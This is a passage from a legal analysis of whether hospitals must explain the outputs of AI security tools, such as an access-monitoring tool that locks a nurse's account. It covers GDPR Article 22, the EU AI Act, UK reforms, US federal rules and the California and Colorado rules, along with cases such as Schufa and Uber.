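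Hospitals also have good reason not to rely on published results. *Trustworthy AI-Powered Intrusion Detection for the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (Islam, Datta and Akhter, 2026) reviews 24 main studies on securing connected medical devices. Reported accuracy on standard test data often exceeded 95%, but systems generalised poorly from one dataset to another, and researchers had tested them too little in real operation. Alqazzaz's system has the same limitation, since its accuracy figures of 99.47% and 98.92% come from two widely used test datasets. An explanation might help an engineer find out why a detector fails in a new hospital, but the hospital would first have to discover the failure by testing the detector there.

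To meet its accountability duties, the hospital could write a memo explaining why it set the threshold at 0.60. The memo might compare how many snoopers the tool would catch and how many innocent employees it would lock out at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and name the person who chose the threshold. The impact assessment could include the same figures and describe what happens to a nurse who loses access during a shift and how quickly someone can restore it.

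The hospital can even test how a particular input affects the tool's results without explaining any single score. Suppose the tool uses employees' home addresses to detect those looking up their neighbours. The hospital has to show that it needs this data, so it could run the tool with and without the addresses. If the tool catches as many snoopers without the addresses, the hospital should stop using them.

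Saaristo also found that explanation methods could expose sensitive information by highlighting influential patient features and unusual patterns in the data. A hospital that stored an explanation of every alert would have more personal data to protect. Goncalves and Correia see a similar risk in audit files and recommend storing references and hashes instead of raw data.

### When a report has to account for the tool

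Testing and good records are probably enough to prove compliance for most of a hospital's security tools. They are less likely to be enough when the hospital must tell a regulator what happened in a breach. As under HIPAA's breach rules, a score alone is not enough, but the hospital can usually get the facts from its logs. An explanation could still save time, which matters because the GDPR sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. For example, if an alert shows that the score came mostly from an unusual number of downloads, the analyst can check those first. Article 33 of the GDPR does let the hospital send information in stages if it does not have everything at once.

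Explanations matter more if the alert is the only evidence left. Suppose an intrusion detection system flags a server, but the hospital deletes detailed network records after a week and nobody opens the alert until the tenth day. The alert's score shows that something looked wrong, but not what data left the server. If the system had stored a reason with the alert, such as 40 gigabytes sent overnight to an unfamiliar address, the hospital could include that in its report. Keeping the network records longer would be better, because an analyst could then check whether the stored reason was correct.

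An explanation matters most when the security tool itself causes the incident. Suppose that after an update, a tool mistakes a routine backup for ransomware and disconnects the laboratory's servers, leaving doctors without test results for six hours. This could be a significant incident under NIS2, with the tool's mistake as its root cause. The hospital could replay the same activity through the old and new versions to confirm that the update caused the mistake, and that might be enough to identify the probable cause. But the final report must also cover the measures taken in response, and the hospital can hardly promise that the fault is fixed if neither it nor the vendor knows why the tool made the mistake. The hospital could turn off automatic disconnection, but it would then respond more slowly to real attacks.

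Similarly, a hospital can detect bias by counting alerts, but to correct it the hospital needs to know which inputs are responsible. It could remove inputs one at a time and retrain the model, though the vendor may be the only one able to do that. A feature attribution could narrow down which inputs to test.

Some tools are opaque because the vendor withholds information, even if the model is simple. A hospital can test such a tool, but it can't document where the training data came from if the vendor won't say. Article 24 still makes the hospital responsible for demonstrating compliance. The EDPS advises EU institutions to assess the risks before committing money and to put their requirements in the call for tenders. If an institution can't reasonably reduce a system's risks, it may have to find a different solution. A hospital that took this advice would ask vendors for test results, version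 histories, notice of updates and help with investigations. These would probably be more useful than a SHAP chart beside every alert.

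## Other laws that demand explanations of automated outputs

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation that, unlike the GDPR's, can apply when a human made the decision. The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of Article 22. American regulators have written rules for clinical software and, in some states, for automated decisions about work and credit. Most hospital security tools fall outside all of these laws. It is less clear whether the tool that locked the nurse's account does, because it monitors employees.

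### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it. For the access-monitoring tool, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the deployer must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This last condition is more generous than anything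 in the GDPR because it depends on the person's own view.

Article 86 is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The privacy officer might read the alert, check the log, interview the nurse and issue a formal warning. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling does not cover this decision, because a human clearly made it. But Article 86 applies if the tool is high-risk and the officer based the warning on its output.

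The nurse might learn less from Article 86 than from the GDPR's right. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role, and a hospital could argue that it's enough to say that the tool flagged the session for review and the officer then relied on the log and the interview. That would explain the warning, but not why the tool flagged that session. If the officer had relied on the tool's score, the hospital would find it harder to leave the factors behind the score out of the decision's "main elements".

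Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. The restriction to high-risk systems is more serious than the overlap with the GDPR. The GDPR's right already covers the automatic lock if the lock is a solely automated decision, so Article 86 mainly adds a right for decisions that people make with a tool's help, but those include most decisions about hospital staff.

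### Whether a security tool is high-risk

Annex III lists eight areas, including employment, credit, public benefits and critical infrastructure, but only specified uses within each area count as high-risk. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2, which covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Healthcare is not on that list, so the exclusion makes no difference to a hospital, although readers sometimes think it is why security tools fall outside Article 86.

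Point 2 also covers only safety components, which protect people or property from physical harm. Under Recital 55 of the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity do not qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of these cybersecurity components, including a decoy system that identifies attackers, software that helps detect unauthorised access, and software that detects suspicious email addresses. A hospital's email filter and intrusion detection system are similar to these examples.

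The guidelines then state, a little too broadly, that a system without a direct safety role "cannot be classified as high-risk" under the article that covers Annex III. The passage concerns only point 2, though a vendor could quote it as a general exemption for security products. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission explains that a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes any one of the listed uses. A security product could therefore fall outside point 2 and still be high-risk under point 4, on employment.

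Point 4(b) covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, because such systems can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers (*Recital 57* of the Act). Under the draft guidelines, either monitoring or evaluating is enough. Behaviour includes a worker's "adherence or potential adherence to workplace rules", with employee risk profiling as an example. An access-monitoring tool fits this description well because it estimates the likelihood that an employee broke the rule against opening records without a reason.

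However, the guidelines leave out two groups of systems that could include the same tool. The first is systems that employers use only to meet external legal obligations, such as logging transactions to comply with market abuse rules, if they do not also use them to evaluate workers. The second is systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" for medical or safety reasons or to protect property and company assets. A hospital could say that it runs the tool because the GDPR and NIS2 require it to secure patient data, or that patient records are among the assets it has to protect.

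Both arguments work for a tool that only helps the security team find stolen passwords. They are much weaker when the tool's scores support warnings and dismissals, because the hospital is then also using it to judge how employees behave. It would be strange if the exceptions covered this, since they would then exempt the guidelines' own example of employee risk profiling. The hospital's best reply is that punishing snooping is part of protecting records, not a separate employment purpose. The draft does not address that reply, and courts could accept it.

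Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, because the European Commission classifies a system by its purpose. A vendor also cannot avoid the classification by splitting the product into one module that scores sessions and another that locks accounts, because under the guidelines, linked components with a shared purpose count as a single system. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it never exempts systems that profile people, which includes scoring a nurse's behaviour.

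The guidelines do not, however, treat a system as high-risk if it helps workers avoid mistakes and flags problems only to them. For example, a hospital's record system could tell a nurse that the schedule shows no care relationship and ask whether to continue. If no one else saw the answer, the system would fall outside point 4(b), but it would be of little use against deliberate snooping.

Under the guidelines, a definitive suspension from a work platform, such as a delivery or tutoring app, can amount to ending the working relationship, and lengthy or frequent suspensions may have similar effects. In one example, software suspends a tutor's account for a month after three weeks of low ratings. The nurse's lock is milder because the nurse remains employed and paid, and someone can lift the lock within the hour. Repeated locks that kept a nurse away from clinical work would be closer to the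 platform cases.

The draft guidelines don't bind anyone yet. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the consultation would run until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will only be the Commission's interpretation.

### What the vendor must tell the hospital

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act come closer than any other provision to what security vendors claim the GDPR requires. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and performance for particular groups of people. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output. The words "where applicable"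 suggest that a system can be lawful without a built-in explanation feature.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse a result. With the hospital's tool, the privacy officer would need enough information to judge whether to trust a score of 0.80, and a way to undo the lock.

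Here the vendor gives the explanation to the hospital, and the nurse has no right to it. The nurse benefits indirectly, because a hospital that can't interpret a score will struggle to explain it clearly under Article 86. The Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

How transparent a system must be remains unclear because the technical standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development.

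A detector inside a medical device could come under the same duties through a different provision of the Act. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, including the one on medical devices. Since the 2026 amendment, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people. An intrusion detector built into an infusion pump might qualify if its failure could let an attacker change a dose. Its provider would then have to give the hospital the information that Article 13 requires, but the right in Article 86 would not apply, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III.

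### When the AI Act's duties begin

The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed the rules on classification, the requirements in Articles 13 and 14, and the duties of providers and deployers. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

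Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 starts to apply, and that date is still formally correct.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 probably does not help anyone yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then the right has little content, even if Article 86 itself already applies because the legislators left it off their list of postponed provisions. Another amended clause exempts high-risk systems from the Act if they are already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. This exemption would cover any high-risk tools that hospitals use today.

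The clause on existing systems could keep some tools outside the Act for years. As the European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, the clause also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A private hospital could buy a copy of a tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2026 and owe its staff no explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which probably includes those made for many public hospitals. Security vendors often update their models, so whether their tools stay outside the Act will depend largely on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change to its design.

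The AI Act does not affect the GDPR, which continues to apply. Until at least December 2027, a European nurse who wants an explanation will have to rely on the GDPR.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU but has since changed its rule on automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Controllers that provide safeguards may now take significant decisions by automated means alone, unless the decision involves special category data, such as health data. A British hospital therefore no longer needs to justify an automatic lock under one of the three exceptions in the EU's version.

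The safeguards in the UK's Article 22C require the controller to give people information about significant automated decisions taken about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The EU's Article 22(3) does not list information among its safeguards. In the UK, the hospital would have to give the nurse information about the lock as a condition of using it. But "information about" a decision could mean much less than the reasons for it, and the 2025 ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

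The exception for special category data could matter a good deal to hospitals. The access-monitoring tool reads appointments and admissions, which reveal something about patients' health. Although the tool's decision is about the nurse, Article 22B restricts decisions based even partly on such data and does not clearly require that the data be about the person affected. If courts read it literally, the automatic lock would need explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest. The more permissive British rule would then do little for the tool that a hospital most wants to automate.

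A private hospital also has to choose its legal basis carefully. The 2025 Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including the prevention and detection of crime, which controllers can rely on without weighing them against people's rights. Snooping on medical records can be a crime, so the list seems to cover it. A controller that relies on the list cannot make significant decisions by automated means alone, so the hospital could use this basis to alert the privacy office but would need another one for the lock.

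British guidance on what explanations should contain predates the new articles. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. It describes six kinds of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, what data the system used, its fairness, its safety and performance, and its likely impact. The guidance is not law, but it also covers decisions that people make with AI's help, so an organisation following it would explain the warning as well as the lock. A nurse might most want to know who is responsible, so that she can call that person.

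### Federal rules for American clinical software

American federal rules for predictive software in healthcare were written with treatment in mind. In 2024 HHS adopted 45 CFR 92.210 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in healthcare programmes that receive federal money. Hospitals must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

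The rule gives a hospital a reason to ask vendors what their models use, since it can hardly look for the inputs the rule covers otherwise, but it does not oblige the hospital to explain anything to a patient. It covers only tools that support clinical decision-making, which leaves out the hospital's security products. Surnames often reflect national origin, so the hospital might well need to examine a clinical model that compared them. When the access-monitoring tool compares surnames, the decision concerns a nurse's account and falls outside the rule, although general employment discrimination law still applies.

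The second federal rule covers electronic health records. HHS runs a voluntary certification programme for records software, and a 2024 rule known as HTI-1 added transparency requirements for predictive tools that the software's developers supply as part of a certified product. From January 2025, users had to be able to see details such as the tool's intended use, the data used to train it, how its developers tested its validity and fairness, and how they keep it up to date. Developers owed this information to hospitals and their clinicians, not to patients. The information described the model in general, so it would not have explained individual predictions.

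In December 2025 HHS proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed these disclosures along with many other certification requirements. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, reported on 26 October that the final rule keeps most of the proposal's core objectives but is significantly scaled back from the sweeping overhaul HHS first planned. The proposal therefore does not reliably show which disclosures still apply, and a hospital that depends on them should check the final rule.

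The change matters little for security tools. The certification requirement never covered a separate company's access-monitoring product, even if it reads the record system's audit log. It was less clear whether the requirement covered a tool built into the records software by its maker, because HTI-1 defined predictive tools as technology that supports decision-making, without limiting this to clinical decisions.

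### California and Colorado

Among American states, California offers the nurse the best chance of getting an explanation. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027, Rijo reports. The rules cover decisions about financial services, housing, education, healthcare and employment, including suspension and dismissal. A business that uses the technology for such a decision must notify people beforehand. On request, it must also tell the person why it used the technology, how the technology's logic produced an output about them, and what the outcome was. This explanation is fairly close to the one the Court of Justice requires.

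The nurse has this right only under certain conditions. The rules are part of California's consumer privacy law, which covers employees' data but generally applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size. It therefore does not cover most non-profit and public hospitals. The technology must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A forty-minute account lock does not clearly count as a "suspension" in the employment sense, but if software took the nurse off the rota without anyone's approval, that might.

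Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A privacy officer who approves suspensions without understanding the scores does not meet that standard, so the hospital would still owe the nurse an explanation. Of the American rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring that the people who act on alerts understand them.

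California also lets a business leave out of its notices and answers any information that would compromise its ability to prevent, detect or investigate security incidents, or to resist fraud and other malicious or illegal acts. The exception covers particular details and does not exempt whole categories of product. The hospital could withhold the 0.60 threshold if disclosing it would help people avoid detection, but it would still have to give the nurse the rest of the answer.

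Colorado's 2024 AI law covers consequential decisions in areas such as employment, lending, healthcare, housing and insurance. When an AI system is a substantial factor in a decision against someone, the organisation using it must state the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed, and what data it used. The person can correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. The duty applies even when a human makes the final decision, and the organisation must give its reasons without being asked.

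Colorado's 2024 law names cybersecurity, anti-malware and firewall technology among the systems that are not high-risk, unless they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. A firewall in ordinary use would keep this exemption, but an access-monitoring tool would lose it once its score substantially influenced a dismissal. The law was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026 to give itself time to reconsider the text. The 2024 version shows how legislators thought security tools should be treated, but an employer in Colorado would need to check what has replaced or amended it.

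### How these laws treat security

| Law | Decisions it covers | Treatment of security tools |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Listed uses, including employment, credit and public benefits | No general exemption; cybersecurity alone is not a safety function, and draft guidelines leave out tools used purely to protect assets |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Any significant, solely automated decision | No express exemption for security tools |
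| 45 CFR 92.210 | Clinical decisions | Outside the definition |
| HTI-1, before HTI-5 | Decisions supported by certified records software | Separate products outside; built-in tools unclear |
| California's rules | Finance, housing, education, healthcare and employment | Business may withhold details that would weaken security |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Similar areas, plus insurance, legal and government services | Exempt unless a substantial factor in a consequential decision |

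Legislators mostly aimed these laws at decisions that give or deny people something important, such as a job, a loan or medical treatment. Intrusion detection systems and malware filters rarely make such decisions, so these laws would usually not cover them even without an exemption. The express exemptions mainly reassure vendors that a product does not become high-risk merely because it uses AI or is used in an important setting.

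Those exemptions weaken when a tool starts to affect someone's employment. Colorado's law states this explicitly, and the AI Act's draft guidelines reach a similar result by excluding security monitoring only when the employer uses it for nothing else. The same software can therefore be treated differently at two hospitals. A hospital that keeps each nurse's scores for a year and brings them to disciplinary meetings should expect to explain them, unlike one that uses the scores only to find and reset stolen passwords.

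## When a security tool makes a decision about a person

The nurse can rely on the 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria only if the account lock was a solely automated decision under Article 22(1) of the GDPR. Some lawyers think the right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h) should also cover partly automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) compares a Dutch appeal court, which limited the right to solely automated decisions, with Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. National courts still disagree on this point, according to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026).

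Article 22(1) applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The article does not mention machine learning, so a fixed rule such as "lock any account above 0.60" can meet these conditions just as a neural network can.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted the word in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the Schufa case after the German credit agency. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from Schufa. She asked Schufa to disclose her data and erase some entries that she thought were wrong. Schufa told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner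 for Hesse took no action against Schufa, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden.

Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and the Court concluded that the term covers many kinds of act, including the calculation of a credit score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was too low. The Court held that when the recipient of a score "draws strongly" on it like this, producing the score is itself a decision that significantly affects the person.

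The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not have to explain its scores, and the bank could not explain them because it generally did not know how Schufa had calculated them.

The judgment also settled a dispute about whether Article 22(1) applies only when someone objects. The Court called the provision a prohibition in principle, which a controller can breach even if nobody complains. A hospital therefore has to check whether its automatic locks are lawful before switching them on.

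If a vendor calculates the nurse's score of 0.80 on its own servers, and the hospital routinely suspends anyone who scores above 0.75, the Schufa ruling suggests that the vendor's score could be the decision. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling requires the credit agency, as well as the lender, to comply with Article 22. DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI* reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems with credit agencies on the day of the judgment.

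However, Schufa ran its own scoring business and was a controller. A security vendor usually handles staff data on the hospital's instructions, which makes it a "processor" under the GDPR. The hospital remains responsible for both the score and the suspension. The nurse would send the request to the hospital, and the vendor would have to help the hospital answer it. If the vendor combines data from many hospitals to build its own profiles of users, it may also be a controller, as Schufa was.

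The Court did not say how often a recipient must follow a score before the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A privacy officer who upholds 95 of every 100 alerts may be deferring to the tool, or may have investigated each alert and found that the tool is usually right. The hospital could find out by including sessions it knows to be innocent among the alerts and checking whether the officer clears them.

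Many scores only lead someone to look at a log. The hospital may draw strongly on the score when it chooses which logs to open, but opening a log has little effect on the nurse. A score with lasting consequences for the nurse is more serious. Mike distinguishes between passing someone over in a single transaction, which is not significant enough for Article 22, and flagging or downgrading someone in a way that affects their later opportunities. Suppose a single score of 0.80 put the nurse on a watch list, and the hospital then lowered the threshold for locking the nurse's account from 0.60 to 0.40 for the next year. The listing could be a significant decision even if the account was never locked. Mike draws this distinction from disputes about matters such as credit and platform work, so applying it to security alerts is an extrapolation.

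### What counts as human involvement

Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, controllers cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who has no effect on the decision. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, repeats this test and adds that the controller's impact assessment should record how much people are involved and at what stage.

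Under the guidelines, a decision is solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. If a person instead reviews the output as a recommendation and considers other factors, the decision is not solely automated.

The consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives more practical advice. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer quickly notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, a misplaced comma makes an amount look fraudulent. The nurse's unscheduled shift is the same kind of problem. A reviewer who sees only the schedule and the score will repeat the tool's mistake, so the privacy officer needs to be able to check other sources,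 for instance by phoning the ward.

People also find it hard to overrule a number, according to the Dutch paper. An interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership may start to doubt that impression if an algorithm has given the applicant a 9. A privacy officer could have the same difficulty with a score of 0.80, especially with 150 other alerts waiting and a "confirm" button beside each one.

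This gives hospitals a reason to want understandable alerts, separate from any need to explain them to the nurse. Mike argues that review is rubber-stamping if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no power to depart from it. An officer who knows that the score came mostly from a shared surname can judge how much the score proves. But an officer can also review the alert properly by checking the log and calling the ward, without understanding the model, as with HIPAA's activity review.

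A person also has to make the decision before the account locks, or the lock is still solely automated. A later review may supply the human intervention that Article 22(3) requires as a safeguard. The Dutch paper distinguishes between human involvement before and after the lock, which vendors' phrase "human in the loop" usually doesn't. A help desk that restores accounts within five minutes makes an automatic lock much less harmful, which matters under the third condition, but the lock is still solely automated.

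Under the guidelines, the test is whether a person influenced the particular result, not whether somebody chose the threshold of 0.60. If a hospital could count choosing the threshold as a human decision, Article 22 would cover almost nothing, since people choose the rules for nearly every automated system.

### The drivers Uber dismissed for suspected fraud

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the four Uber drivers' case on 4 April 2023, eight months before the Schufa ruling. Uber had messaged them that the decision to close their accounts was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

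Uber said that its ERAF system only detected possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

A lower court had accepted Uber's account in March 2021. EU Law Analysis' *The Ola Uber judgments* (2021) explains that the drivers had not contested it, so the court found no fully automated decision and refused them information about the algorithm.

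On appeal, the court did not accept Uber's account without evidence. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted them or let them give their side. The employees worked remotely in Kraków, and Uber had not made their qualifications or knowledge clear. The court found nothing to show that their part was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whose temporary block ended after a conversation with the risk team.

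The other conditions were easy to meet. The drivers could no longer work through the app, and Uber had ended their contracts, which is a legal effect.

The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible. The interview was not conclusive, because an interviewer can ignore what the driver says, but it was evidence of what happened in this case, while the protocols only described what employees were supposed to do. A hospital that suspends a nurse would do well to record what the nurse said and how the manager took it into account.

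Uber also argued that it could refuse to explain its anti-fraud process because the information would help people get round it and benefit competitors. The court rejected this argument. According to BDK Advokati, it held that the GDPR's exception for other people's rights limits only the right to a copy of personal data, not the right to information about automated decisions. Dutch law also allows a controller to refuse a request when necessary and proportionate to protect others. Metikoš explains that the court found a complete refusal failed either part of this test, because Uber could have given some of the information.

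The second reason is more consistent with the 2025 ruling, under which trade secrets can sometimes limit the right to an explanation. Neither ruling allows a company to withhold all information because some details are sensitive.

In related judgments on the same day, the court considered less drastic decisions. It ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose information about the "fraud probability scores" the company used when allocating work and fares. It also found that Uber's pricing system considerably affected drivers, because a series of small decisions determined their income. Mike develops a similar idea into a general doctrine, under which repeated automated steps can be significant together even if none is significant alone. A nurse whose account locks for twenty minutes every week could make that argument.

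Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", which it said included meaningful human review. It also pointed out that the rulings concerned a few drivers in very specific circumstances. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

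### The fine for automatic account blocks

The April 2023 dismissal case concerned accounts that Uber had permanently closed. The Dutch regulator later penalised Uber for temporary blocks as well, which are much more similar to the nurse's lockout.

The case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the national regulator in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that this is the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion in 2023.

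Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily blocked a driver's account if they detected signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that the driver accepted without intending to complete. The Dutch authority also found that the systems blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently.

CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case and summarises the reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). No human took part in these decisions, and they significantly affected the drivers, who could not take rides or earn money through Uber while blocked. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

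Uber strongly disagrees with the decision. It says that the fraud blocks were usually brief, that it never permanently removed an account for suspected fraud without human review, and that drivers could dispute suspensions. It denies ever automating permanent removals for low ratings. It also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure does not show how many drivers the temporary fraud blocks affected.

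The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether the temporary fraud blocks had a significant effect. In its published reply, Uber relies on how short the blocks were and on what happened afterwards, and does not claim that a person approved each one. A hospital would use the same defence for an automatic lock.

Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine. There is no final court decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Courts do overturn large GDPR fines, and PPC Land cites an analysis finding that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced so far has been annulled or is under challenge. A court could reduce the amount and still agree that the temporary blocks were unlawful. Until a court rules, the case is good evidence of how European regulators read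 Article 22, but weaker evidence of how courts will. The published summaries don't give a minimum length for a block, so they don't show whether a one-hour block would have been long enough.

### Five things a security tool might do

Article 22 treats these actions very differently, even when the same product performs all of them, usually because of the third condition. According to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the 2018 guidelines require an effect that is more than trivial and great or important enough to deserve attention. Other factors in the guidelines are how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes someone or limits their access to work or healthcare.

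**Dropping network traffic** is almost always outside Article 22. The tool judges a connection, usually without identifying the person behind it, and the user often just sees a page that fails to load. The best counterargument is that Article 22(1) does not require a decision to evaluate someone's personality or conduct, only to affect them. If the tool blocks a radiologist's home IP address and the radiologist can't read scans for a whole paid shift, the decision has affected them. Still, a single block like this looks more like an ordinary network fault than a refused loan. A block that lasted for weeks, or that repeatedly hit the same employee, would be more likely to fall under Article 22.

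**Quarantining an email** is also usually outside Article 22. The tool only delays the message, the recipient can often release it, and most quarantined messages are unimportant. But if the filter holds back a patient's description of chest pain, the delay in treatment is serious. The hospital would argue that a decision's significance should depend on how such decisions normally affect people, because otherwise Article 22 would cover every spam filter. That seems right for a single message, but it is less convincing if the filter has started to block everything from one patient's address and neither the patient nor the hospital knows.

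**Locking the nurse's account for an hour** is the most difficult of the five because it is unclear whether the effect on the nurse is significant enough for the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to apply. The lock is clearly automated, and after Schufa it is probably a decision, since it follows from an evaluation of the nurse's behaviour.

The hospital can say that the lock is short and reversible, and that the nurse keeps the job and the pay. The lock is a precaution, like a bank pausing a card, and does not establish that the nurse did anything wrong. The Amsterdam district court took a similar view of Uber's temporary blocks in 2021, finding that they had no lasting effect. Uber's drivers also differ from a salaried nurse because they earned nothing during a block.

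The nurse can argue that work in a modern hospital is nearly impossible without the record system. Colleagues have to take over the nurse's patients and will want to know why. The lock also leaves a record that the nurse was under suspicion, which may count against the nurse at the next alert. The Dutch regulator did not accept Uber's defence that its blocks were brief, even though its drivers could complain afterwards.

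A single one-hour lock probably falls just short of a significant effect if the nurse can quickly reach someone who can lift it. The hospital should not rely on this, because the nurse has the stronger case that the effect is significant if the help desk closes at six and the lock lasts all night, if an agency nurse loses the shift's pay, or if the lock automatically opens a disciplinary file.

**Suspending the nurse** easily meets the third condition. A suspension changes the nurse's position under the employment contract and can damage a career even on full pay. It is solely automated if no person makes the decision, as when software removes the nurse from the rota whenever a score exceeds 0.90, but not if a manager reads the log, hears the nurse's account and could have decided otherwise.

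Most real cases would fall between these two. Suppose a manager signs the suspension after reading a one-line summary with the score. The hospital could argue that the Schufa ruling concerned a score passed between separate organisations, whereas here one hospital is responsible for both the score and the suspension. This is a fair reading of the Court's reasons, but it doesn't help the hospital much, because a signature without any independent assessment would still fail the guidelines' test. The Uber judgment suggests that the hospital would also need evidence of what the manager did.

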